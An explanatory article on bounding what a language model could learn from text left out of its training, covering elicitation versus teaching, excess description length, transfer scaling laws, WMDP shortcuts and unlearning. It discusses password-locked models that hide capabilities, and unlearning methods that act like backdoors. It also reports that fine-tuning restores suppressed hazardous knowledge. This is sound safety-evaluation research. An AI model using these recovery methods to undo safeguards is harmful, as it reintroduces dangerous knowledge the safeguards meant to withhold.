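# Estimating what a language model could learn from public text left out of its training

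## What it means to bound what a model could learn

A language model is a program that predicts text, and most of what it can do comes from the text its developer trained it on. Researchers usually assess a finished model by asking it questions and counting the right answers. The count describes the model as it stands, under the instructions the testers happened to use. Anyone with access to the model can later paste a textbook into its input, connect it to a search engine or train it further, and it may then answer more of the same questions correctly. Several lines of research try to estimate how many more it could answer with the help of *target text*, which is public text that was absent from the model's training or whose effect the developer suppressed afterwards.

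Bounding what a model could learn matters in practice for safety decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, multiple developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Ruling that out requires an upper limit on what a model can do with outside help, but tests mostly give lower limits.

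### How a model takes in text

During pretraining, a developer feeds a neural network a huge amount of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The result is called a base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

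Later training takes much less compute. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a chosen set of examples, such as papers in one field or questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Light fine-tuning* is further training that uses a small fraction of the original training compute.

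Training a low-rank adapter takes even fewer resources. The method, described in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), freezes each original weight matrix and adds a correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is the adapter's rank, and training changes only those two. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), adapters of high enough rank matched or slightly beat full training at getting new knowledge into a 1-billion-parameter model.

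A model can also use text without being trained on it. Its context window is the amount of text it can process at once, including both the prompt and the reply. Documents in the window affect the model's answers while they remain there, but they do not change its weights. Learning from such documents, whether a user pastes them in or a search tool fetches them, is *in-context study*.

Researchers often check whether training on a subject has had any effect by measuring held-out loss, the model's average error in predicting text that they kept out of the training run. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of $p$, the loss on that token is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit and a probability of one quarter gives two. A lower loss means better prediction, but it does not by itself show that the model can answer questions about the subject.

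### Exhibited, possessed and acquirable capability

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Whether a model counts as having a capability therefore depends on the conditions chosen. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability.

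Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single French words into English. It is reasonable for a prompt to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to include a French–English dictionary, which would supply the knowledge the test was meant to measure. Their account is informal, and people could disagree about what counts as "reasonable". Five sample translations in a prompt probably just make the task clear, while five thousand amount to most of a dictionary, and there is no exact number at which examples stop being reasonable.

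Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because an undiscovered prompt might still bring it out. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this problem with password-locked models, which they trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They acknowledge that their definition excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, which matters when users can train the model themselves.

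The remaining case, *acquirable capability*, is what a model could do after studying target text within a stated budget of text, compute, money and skill. Here the model may use the dictionary, either in its prompt or as training data. It could still fail, because it has to find the right entry in the prompt and choose the right sense, or remember thousands of word pairs from training. In subjects harder than vocabulary, it would also have to combine facts from separate documents.

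*Elicitation* brings out a capability the model already has, and *teaching* adds one it lacks. A fine-tuning run can do either. If a model trains on 200 French–English word pairs and then correctly translates thousands of other words, the 200 pairs cannot have taught it those words, so the run must have elicited vocabulary learned in pretraining. If the model improves only on the 200 pairs, the run taught it those pairs. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity) can bring out, and absent ones, which require training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives formal definitions meant to let researchers measure the difference. Both kinds of gain count toward an estimate of acquirable capability, although they call for different explanations.

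### The highest reachable score

Write $M$ for the model, $T$ for the target text and $B$ for the budget. Let $\Pi(T,B)$ be the set of all learning procedures that the budget permits, which includes every way of prompting, searching and fine-tuning and every mixture of them. If $S(\pi(M))$ is the model's score on a given test after procedure $\pi$, then its acquirable capability on that test is

$$A(M,T,B) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi(T,B)} S(\pi(M)).$$

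The number means little unless all three inputs are fixed. If $T$ contained the answer key, any model able to copy would reach 100%. With an unlimited budget, an engineer could train a new, better model and still count it as the original. Adding text or increasing the budget can never lower $A$, because a procedure doesn't have to use the extra. $A$ is never below the exhibited score, because leaving the model unchanged is also a procedure. It is also at least as high as the score the model can reach with its best reasonable prompt, provided that the budget covers the search for that prompt.

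One successful run is enough for a lower bound. If a procedure falls within the budget and the model scores 60% after it, the highest score any procedure could reach within that budget is at least 60%, even if every other procedure does worse. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the safe claim is nearer 57%. If a team tries fifty procedures and reports the best score, that score will be partly luck unless the team chooses the winner on one set of questions and scores it on another.

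$A$ is the best score among all procedures, so an upper bound on it must cover procedures that nobody ran. Experiments show only the best score among the procedures tried, which is a lower bound on $A$. Without further assumptions, the only upper bound is a perfect score. Similarly, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that when tests vary only the prompt, the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst that exists. Testers can't try every prompt, because there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

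Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, went further and concluded that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. In their most telling example, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 5% of one type of task in a cybersecurity benchmark's original test. Another team then built new supporting software around the same model, without retraining it, and it succeeded on 71% of those tasks at the first attempt and on all of them when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart add that in-context learning widens the gap between measured and achievable performance, because a model with some of the skills a task requires might learn the rest from its prompt, and testers have no good way to predict whether it will.

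Evaluations alone can't set a ceiling on a model's capabilities, but they can with an added premise, and the same paper describes one. If evaluators are better than any likely misuser at getting results out of a model, then misusers won't reach a level that the evaluators couldn't. This premise is more plausible for amateurs than for a state, and it is no longer plausible once the weights are public and everyone has the same tools. Che and colleagues take a different premise from engineering, where designers build structures to bear several times the expected load. The equivalent for a model is to give testers powers that ordinary users lack, such as altering the weights, and to assume that this makes up for any tricks the testers missed.

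A mathematical proof can also give an upper bound, under certain assumptions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a limit on how many steps of reasoning a model can carry out reliably and argues that no amount of fine-tuning removes it. The proof allows unlimited training resources but assumes a fixed architecture, a base model that meets certain regularity conditions, and a training procedure whose effects obey a smoothness condition. The limit concerns depth of reasoning, so it would not determine how many facts a model could learn from a set of papers.

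### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four choices each, the target text is 500 published papers, and the budget is $1,000 and one week of an engineer's time. The model scores 30% without the papers, 55% with relevant papers in its prompt, and 60% after fine-tuning on all 500.

Within that budget, the model's acquirable score is at least 60%, minus the sampling margin. For someone who can only write prompts, it is at least 55%. Random guessing scores 25% on such a test, so these scores overstate what the model knows. If the model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses at the rest, its score is $k + 0.25(1-k)$. By this formula, it knew about 7% of the answers at first, 40% when given the papers, and 47% after training.

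The 60% score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Nobody has yet given the papers to the fine-tuned model. The two runs may have answered different questions correctly, so together they could have covered anywhere from 60% to all of the test, and a combined procedure might get much of that. If a second engineer reached 72% next month on the same budget, that would show 60% was never the maximum, without contradicting the original claim of "at least 60%".

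To claim a ceiling of 70%, the first engineer needs a premise such as "no procedure within this budget beats our best by more than ten points". If doubling the spending from $500 to $1,000 raised the score by only one point, or if three independent teams all finished between 57% and 60%, then more work of the same kind would be less likely to pass 70%. But either result would be weak evidence about a different kind of procedure. For GPT-4 Turbo on the cybersecurity tasks, a ten-point margin would have been too small by more than fifty points.

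The scores do not separate elicitation from teaching either. Part of the rise from 30% to 60% may come from knowledge of biology, or whatever the papers covered, that the model already had but used badly in its answers. Another part may have nothing to do with the subject, a problem that affects the benchmark that much of this research relies on.

### The WMDP benchmark and its shortcuts

Researchers cannot publish a test made of dangerous questions, so they use stand-ins. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to,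 or forms part of hazardous knowledge, but not the hazardous knowledge itself.

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to use that knowledge. The inference from a low score applies only to the model as tested, not to the same model with access to a library.

Some questions in the biology part, WMDP-Bio, can be answered without knowing biology, which pushes scores up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which used it to test models trained from scratch without dual-use biology text, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) put the figure at 42% and also found that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of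 the time. A small Gemma model tended to choose that option even when it came first in the list, where it makes no sense.

To test how much such cues help, O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, whereas independent guessing would have produced about 20 such cases. The researchers removed those 405 and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. The score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open model, fell from 72% on the full set to 65% on the subset, and that of their own model trained on unfiltered data fell from 53% to 43%. The filter is probably a little too strict, because a model that knows biology can sometimes spot the one true statement among four without seeing the question. Some of the removed questions therefore did measure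 knowledge.

Shortcuts of this kind weaken a lower bound on knowledge, though the bound on the score still holds. If the invented test above had the same flaw, a model that learned only to prefer long answers during fine-tuning would rise from 30% to 46%. If a model that knows none of the answers can score 46% rather than 25%, a score of 60% implies that the model knows about 26% of the answers rather than 47%. One safeguard is to train the model on multiple-choice questions from other subjects and measure how much its score rises from practice alone. When O'Brien and colleagues did this to their unfiltered model, using nearly 99,000 practice documents that they had screened for biology research terms, its score on the robust subset rose from 43.6% to 45.6%. The gain was small, probably because the model's earlier training already included many questions in that format.

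## Theory: measuring how much a model must absorb

Fine-tuning can raise a model's test score from 30% to 60% by teaching it something new or by eliciting what it already knew. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two, but they should differ in how much the model has to take from the training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Elizabeth Donoway, Hailey Joren, Fabien Roger and Jan Leike, gives a way to measure this in bits. The more bits a gain of a given size takes, the more it suggests teaching rather than elicitation.

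### Loss as the length of a message

The count relies on a link between prediction and compression. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the answers to a set of multiple-choice questions in as few bits as possible. Bob already has the questions, and both have the same model. They can agree on short codes for answers the model gives a high probability and long codes for answers it gives a low one. The best such code uses a number of bits for each answer equal to the model's loss on it. Alice needs 2 bits for an answer if the model gives four options equal probability, but only 0.2 bits if it gives the right answer a probability of about 87%.

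Donoway and colleagues add training to this exchange. Alice and Bob agree in advance on every detail of how they will train, including the random seed. Alice encodes the first answer, or label, with the untrained model and sends it. Bob decodes it, and both then train their copies of the model on that label, so the copies stay identical. Alice encodes the second label with the updated model, and they continue until she has sent every label. If the model is learning, later labels take fewer bits to send. Bob can then train on the same data for as many more passes as they agreed, without receiving anything else from Alice. He ends up with her finished model without her sending any of its weights.

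Part of Alice's message would have been necessary even if both had started with the finished model, because that model is still unsure of some answers. To remove this part, the researchers measure the finished model's average loss on new questions and subtract it once for each of the $n$ labels:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = (c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n) - n\,L_{\text{final}}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of bits needed to encode the $i$-th label using the model trained on only the earlier labels, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The remainder is the *excess description length*, or EDL. It is the number of bits Alice sent that help the model with questions it never trained on.

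### Two runs with the same start and finish

In two training runs on 1,000 labels, the model starts by guessing, at 2 bits per label, and finishes with a test loss of 0.2 bits per label. In run A, Alice sends 2 bits for each of the first 10 labels and 0.2 bits for each of the other 990, a total of 20 + 198 = 218 bits. Subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 bits leaves 18 bits absorbed. In run B, she sends an average of 1.5 bits per label, or 1,500 bits in total, so the model absorbs 1,500 − 200 = 1,300 bits.

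Testing the model before and after training would show no difference between the runs. But in run A ten examples were enough, which suggests that the model already had the capability and the examples only had to show it which task to do. In run B the model was still getting many labels wrong well into the list, as we would expect if it were learning the subject from scratch.

A small EDL does not limit how much a model's performance can improve. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example, whose label carries only a few bits, shows which kind of reply the user wants, and the model can then answer thousands of other sums.

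The trend in EDL per example as the training set grows is a more reliable sign than a single total. In run A it falls from the start, from 1.8 bits with 10 labels to 0.018 bits with 1,000, because the later labels add nothing. To model teaching, Donoway and colleagues analyse a toy task made up of separate concepts, in which a model must see one example of each concept to predict it well. With 100 concepts that each save 2 bits, their formula gives about 0.17 bits per example after 20 examples. The figure peaks at about 0.6 after 179 examples, when the model has met about 83 of the concepts, and falls to about 0.2 after 1,000. With few examples, the finished model still fails on most test questions, so little of what it has absorbed helps. After the peak, most new examples repeat what the model already knows.

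*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments with this measure in which elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. The most convincing evidence comes from an intervention in which Donoway and colleagues knew what the model had already learned, because they had taught it themselves. After they taught it a skill such as multiplication, a task that had shown the teaching pattern showed the elicitation pattern instead, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn.

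### When the count misleads

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average if the training and test questions are independent draws from the same source and no training step is expected to raise the model's loss on the whole range of questions. Small training steps usually meet the second condition, as does stopping before the model overfits. Very large steps can break it, and so can training so long that the model memorises its examples and gets worse at new ones. If 1,000 labels average 0.5 bits each in the first pass but overtraining leaves a test loss of 0.6 bits, EDL is 500 − 600 = −100 bits. A clearly negative result is therefore a sign that training damaged the model. This is most likely when a team trains for many passes over a small set of papers.

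EDL also depends on the training method. Suppose the model in run A trains in such small steps that each of the 1,000 labels still takes 2 bits to encode in the first pass, and only later passes bring the test loss down to 0.2. EDL is then 1,800 bits, more than in run B, even though the same model needed only ten examples before. So a low EDL with a large gain is fairly good evidence that the model nearly had the capability already, but a high EDL may only mean that the training was inefficient. Comparisons between models make sense only if the training method is the same.

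Models learn the format of an answer as well as its content, which also complicates the measurement. Suppose every label is a sentence such as "The answer is C", and its fixed words take 10 bits to encode at first and none after 20 examples. If that number falls steadily, the model absorbs about 100 bits from those words, even if its choice of letter never improves. That is 5 bits per example with 20 labels and 0.1 with 1,000, the same falling curve that elicitation produces. A team that looked only at this curve could conclude that the model already knew a subject it had not begun to learn.

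Donoway and colleagues predict that in such tasks EDL per example may fall while the model learns the format and rise once it starts learning the subject. But the derivation in their appendix, which assumes that both losses fall in a straight line, gives a rise, a possible plateau and then a fall. The shape of the curve is therefore a poor way to tell format from content. Counting only the bits in the answer is safer, as is teaching the format beforehand, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with practice questions from other subjects.

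EDL is also an average over the test questions, so a model could master one specialised topic with little change in EDL. For example, a rule that saves 2 bits on one question in a hundred improves the average loss by only 0.02 bits per question. An evaluator worried about a particular topic would have to measure it separately.

### How few numbers can carry the change

Researchers can also limit how many parameters training may change and measure how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning remains. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) did this with randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If the pretrained model scored 40% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, recovering half the gap would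 mean a score of 60%. An S-shaped curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across several model families and types of task.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, to adjust a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Training them with reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, from 76% to 91%. A course in arithmetic can't fit into 26 bytes, so the model must have known nearly all of it already.

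The result is less dramatic given that the Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. They also list the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K in a different set of experiments, so part of the 15-point gain may have come from adjusting to one test setup. And although the update was tiny, finding it took some 90,000 attempted solutions, because the model went through about 7,500 problems three times and made four attempts at each problem every time.

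Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because supervised training pushes a model to reproduce every word of a sample solution, including details that don't matter, while reinforcement learning gives it feedback only on whether its own answer was right. A team that had tried only supervised training would have underestimated the reachable score by eight points.

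For facts the model doesn't know, the ranking reverses. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted random two-digit secrets in the training data for a low-rank adapter. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secrets' bits. Reinforcement learning stored none, because it rewards only answers the model produces, and the model rarely or never produced the secrets. Estimates of what a model could learn from target text therefore need at least one method that shows the model the text.

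### The scaling law for transfer

An older approach measures the value of earlier training in units of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on the programming language Python from scratch and others on ordinary text first and Python afterwards. They then asked how much extra Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$, and found that it followed a simple formula when Python was scarce:

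$$D_T = k \, (D_F)^{\alpha} \, N^{\beta}.$$

$D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those for the vocabulary. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted values were $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$. For a model with 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on ordinary text would be worth about 140 million more characters of Python, or roughly 470 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues put this ratio at about 1,000 in a plot of the same case, so the formula is better treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Since $\beta$ is about twice $\alpha$, making the model ten times larger increases the amount transferred about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python.

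The formula applies only when the fine-tuning data are at most a tenth of what a model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. With plentiful data, small pretrained models did worse than small models trained from scratch, as if pretraining had made them less able to adapt. Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python as the target and warned that the pattern might not hold for other pairs of subjects. Researchers have also studied a similar question in reverse, by counting how many tokens a model trained without a chosen body of text needs to catch up.

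Later work widened the test. Matthew Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, who is not the Barnett of Barnett and Thiergart, noted the restriction to English and Python and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on five datasets. The study used a formula from earlier research on images:

$$L(p,f) = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E.$$

$L$ is the loss, $p$ the amount of pretraining and $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data. The constants $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data and have new values here. $G$ is the transfer gap, the part of the loss that only more fine-tuning data can reduce. It ranged from 0.17 for recent mathematics papers to 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented people. The fitted formula predicts that, even with unlimited pretraining, going from 10 to 1,000 fine-tuning data points would lower the loss by 0.84 on the encyclopedia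 but by only 0.03 on the mathematics papers. This makes sense, because pretraining can teach a model how mathematicians write but not where an invented person was born. Target text full of facts found nowhere else would probably behave more like the encyclopedia.

An unfamiliar subject can still have a small gap, though. The genome of a house cat had a gap of 0.55, compared with 1.31 for a statistics textbook. Matthew Barnett attributes this to the genome's high $E$, the loss that remains however much data the model gets. Much of a genome is effectively random to the model, so the model can learn little about it from any source.

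### Looking for an upper bound

If the formula held everywhere, no amount of pretraining or fine-tuning data would bring the loss below $E$. Evaluators could then get the performance ceiling they want by converting $E$ from a loss into a test score. But $E$ comes from fitting a curve to one model size and one way of training, and Matthew Barnett warns that other formulas might fit better.

EDL doesn't give a ceiling either. Donoway and colleagues derive what they call a bound on improvement from an equation that splits the fall in loss during a run into two parts. The first is the difference between the starting loss and the average loss over the first pass, and the second is EDL per example. In run A the loss fell by 1.8 bits, and the parts were 1.782 and 0.018. In run B they were 0.5 and 1.3. Both calculations need the final loss, so they describe a finished run and can't show how far a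 better one would get. The paper leaves open whether EDL curves can predict the highest performance a model could reach.

Another measure comes closer to the definition of acquirable capability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task for a given model as the length of the shortest program that gets the model to a chosen score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or adapter weights. In the notation used earlier, for a score $s$ and programs $P$ that can use the model $M$,

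$$C(s \mid M) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : S(P(M)) \ge s\}.$$

If the budget is a number of bits, the acquirable score is the highest $s$ whose complexity fits within it. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B, an open model that had only been pretrained, to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such a program, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

No procedure can calculate the shortest program length in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues can only report the shortest programs they found. These give upper bounds on the length needed and lower bounds on capability, because somebody may yet find a shorter program or a better one of the same length. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* likewise describes its results as upper bounds on the number of parameters needed. Program length also leaves out the work of finding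 the program, so a short program may still have taken a lot of work to find.

Storage capacity puts an upper bound on how much a model can hold, which is a different quantity from how much it must absorb. Tan and colleagues trained adapters to memorise sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict better than chance only if it has stored them. The low-rank adapters held between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) estimated that whole models can store at most 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

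These limits are too high to exclude much. If an engineer added the rank-16 adapter, with its 131,000 parameters, to each of 100 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the adapters could hold about 26 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. If storing a paper word for word took 40,000 bits, all 500 papers in the earlier example would fit, since they would need 20 million. The measured capacities were also still rising slowly when training ended. The strict limit is the number of bits in each stored parameter, usually 16 or 32, which leaves even more room. A storage limit would matter to someone trying to put thousands of unrelated facts into a tiny adapter, but they could use a larger adapter or put the facts in the prompt. Storage limits don't constrain elicitation, as the 208-bit update to the Qwen model shows.

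That leaves extrapolation, in which researchers measure a series of small models and extend the trend to a large one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict test scores from pretraining loss. After a standard transformation, the scores closely followed a straight line in only 18 tasks, or 39%. In others they got worse as the models improved, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. For a safety estimate, the most troubling tasks were those where the score stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, because the jump is hard to predict from small models.

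The trends also depended on choices that seem minor. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text, a different pretraining dataset looked better for one reading-comprehension task. A common-sense test gave a clean trend in one team's experiments and an irregular one in another's. Some tasks do scale smoothly, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may make such predictions more reliable. But a good fit on one test is weak evidence that another test will follow the same pattern.

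Fine-tuning experiments show the same problem. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* trained Qwen models of three sizes on as few as 29 worked solutions written by a stronger model. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered much of the reasoning performance its developers could have hoped to bring out. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models improved slightly or got worse, even though their held-out loss went down. A team that tested only the smaller models would have concluded that 29 examples do almost nothing.

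## Experiments on models made to forget text

Comparing a model trained on a text with one that wasn't is a direct way to measure what the text adds. Training a large model again without the text is expensive, so many researchers instead train a finished model further until its outputs no longer show what it learned from the text, producing an *unlearned model*. If the extra training erased the knowledge, an evaluator could reintroduce the text, measure the gain and use it to estimate what a model never trained on the text could learn from it. But most unlearning methods leave much of the knowledge in the weights, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

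### Two ways to suppress a subject

Unlearning methods use a forget set, which contains text on the subject to suppress, and a retain set, which contains ordinary text on which the model should behave as before. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the model to make it worse at predicting the forget set. Used alone, gradient ascent also damages the model's other abilities, so most methods add a penalty for changes in the model's behavior on the retain set.

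Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the inside of the network. Each layer of a model turns every token into a list of numbers, its representation, which the next layer uses. Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU along with the WMDP benchmark, train a few layers to turn every token of the forget set into roughly the same meaningless vector. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2.$$

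Here $h(t)$ is the representation of token $t$ in the model under training and $h_0(t)$ is its representation in the original model. The vector $u$ points in a random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method preserves the original representations of ordinary text. Later layers receive much the same noise whatever the forget text was about, so they get no useful information about its content.

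*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that once an RMU model detects a suppressed concept, it distorts the representations of all the tokens that follow in the prompt. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, and argue that such methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it. An experiment by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the unlearning benchmark BLUR, is consistent with this. When they replaced one wrong option in general-knowledge questions with a term from the forget set, the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%, even though the right answers were the same. A model unlearned by gradient ascent stayed at about 58%.

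Circuit breaking is a close relative of RMU. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to interrupt a model while it is producing a harmful answer, so their training set contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them. They found a random target vector unnecessary. Their loss pushes each new representation until it is at right angles to the old one:

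$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0, \frac{h(t) \cdot h_0(t)}{\lVert h(t) \rVert \, \lVert h_0(t) \rVert}\right).$$

If the original representation were (3, 4), a new representation of (4, −3) would bring this loss to zero, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. A second term keeps the representations of ordinary text close to their original values. Its weight starts at zero and rises until the two terms have equal weight at the end of training.

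Circuit breakers reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with from 38% to 4%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The attacks altered the prompt, its numerical encoding or the model's internal activity, but none retrained the weights. The harmful answers became much harder to elicit, but the model may still have the underlying knowledge.

Hiding knowledge is enough for some purposes. Li and colleagues proposed RMU mainly for models that stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can apply it last, even after a customer has fine-tuned the model. An evaluator who wants a model that doesn't know a subject needs a method that removes the knowledge.

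### The T and V test

In a relearning experiment, researchers fine-tune an unlearned model and measure how much of its old performance returns. If they train it on the forget set itself, a gain could come from eliciting knowledge the model still had, teaching it that knowledge again, or both. A fast recovery suggests elicitation, but nobody knows in advance how many training steps distinguish elicitation from teaching, and some unlearning methods are designed to slow fine-tuning.

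Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a strict definition of removal. Suppose the fact to remove is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the model's original weights would be slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the weights afterwards would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation. In information theory terms, the unlearned weights and the answer must have zero mutual information. The definition covers only facts that a model can't work out from other facts.

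Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

Suppose T contains the year Pac-Man came out and V contains the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. Training on the first date can't teach a model the second. If training on T still raises the model's score on V, the answers must already have been in the weights and the training must have undone whatever was blocking them, so the gain on V is elicitation rather than teaching.

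Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model with four-option questions, so that the model couldn't succeed just by reversing a change in format. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain penalty, and training on wrong answers. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%.

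The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the relearned model scored 61.6%. Correcting for guessing with the earlier formula would reduce these scores to 60% and about 49%, so about 81% of the knowledge would have come back, which is still most of it.

Stronger unlearning did not remove the facts from the model. For the historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, the level of guessing, and training on T still restored a high score on V.

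### How far the independence assumption holds

The argument fails if T teaches something about V. Deeb and Roger tested this with randomly generated names and birth years for invented people. They took a model that had never seen these birth years and trained it on T. Its best score on V across several learning rates and training lengths was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the difference may be luck, because they reported the best of several results.

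The same check is impossible for historical dates or WMDP questions, because those facts were already in the model's pretraining data. For WMDP, Deeb and Roger removed questions that used a common template or resembled another question, which left 785 of 3,260, and they inspected the closest remaining pairs by hand. This deals with shared facts but not with shared shortcuts, such as choosing the longest option. The recovery rate partly accounts for these shortcuts, since the original model gets the same training and could learn them too. Such shortcuts are less likely to work on the historical dates, and recovery was high there too.

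The birthdays also produced the one clear exception, when the model had learned them by fine-tuning and not in pretraining. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so few of the facts can have been recovered. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on newly taught facts make unlearning look better than it is. In an earlier version of the experiment, the facts had seemed recoverable, but a few names appeared twice with different birthdays. Correcting this after a reviewer's question reversed the result.

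The best evidence of independence therefore comes from the least typical kind of knowledge. A further experiment partly addresses this weakness. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and unlearned the birthdays by changing only the second half. The knowledge had to be intact, because unlearning had not changed the layers that stored it. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after training on T, so the test correctly detected knowledge that was known to be present.

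A low score on V is harder to interpret. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing T might not raise the score on V, even if the weights still contained the facts in V. The test therefore gives a lower bound on what remains in the weights. It also can't be used for skills such as programming, which don't split into independent facts.

### Relearning from public articles

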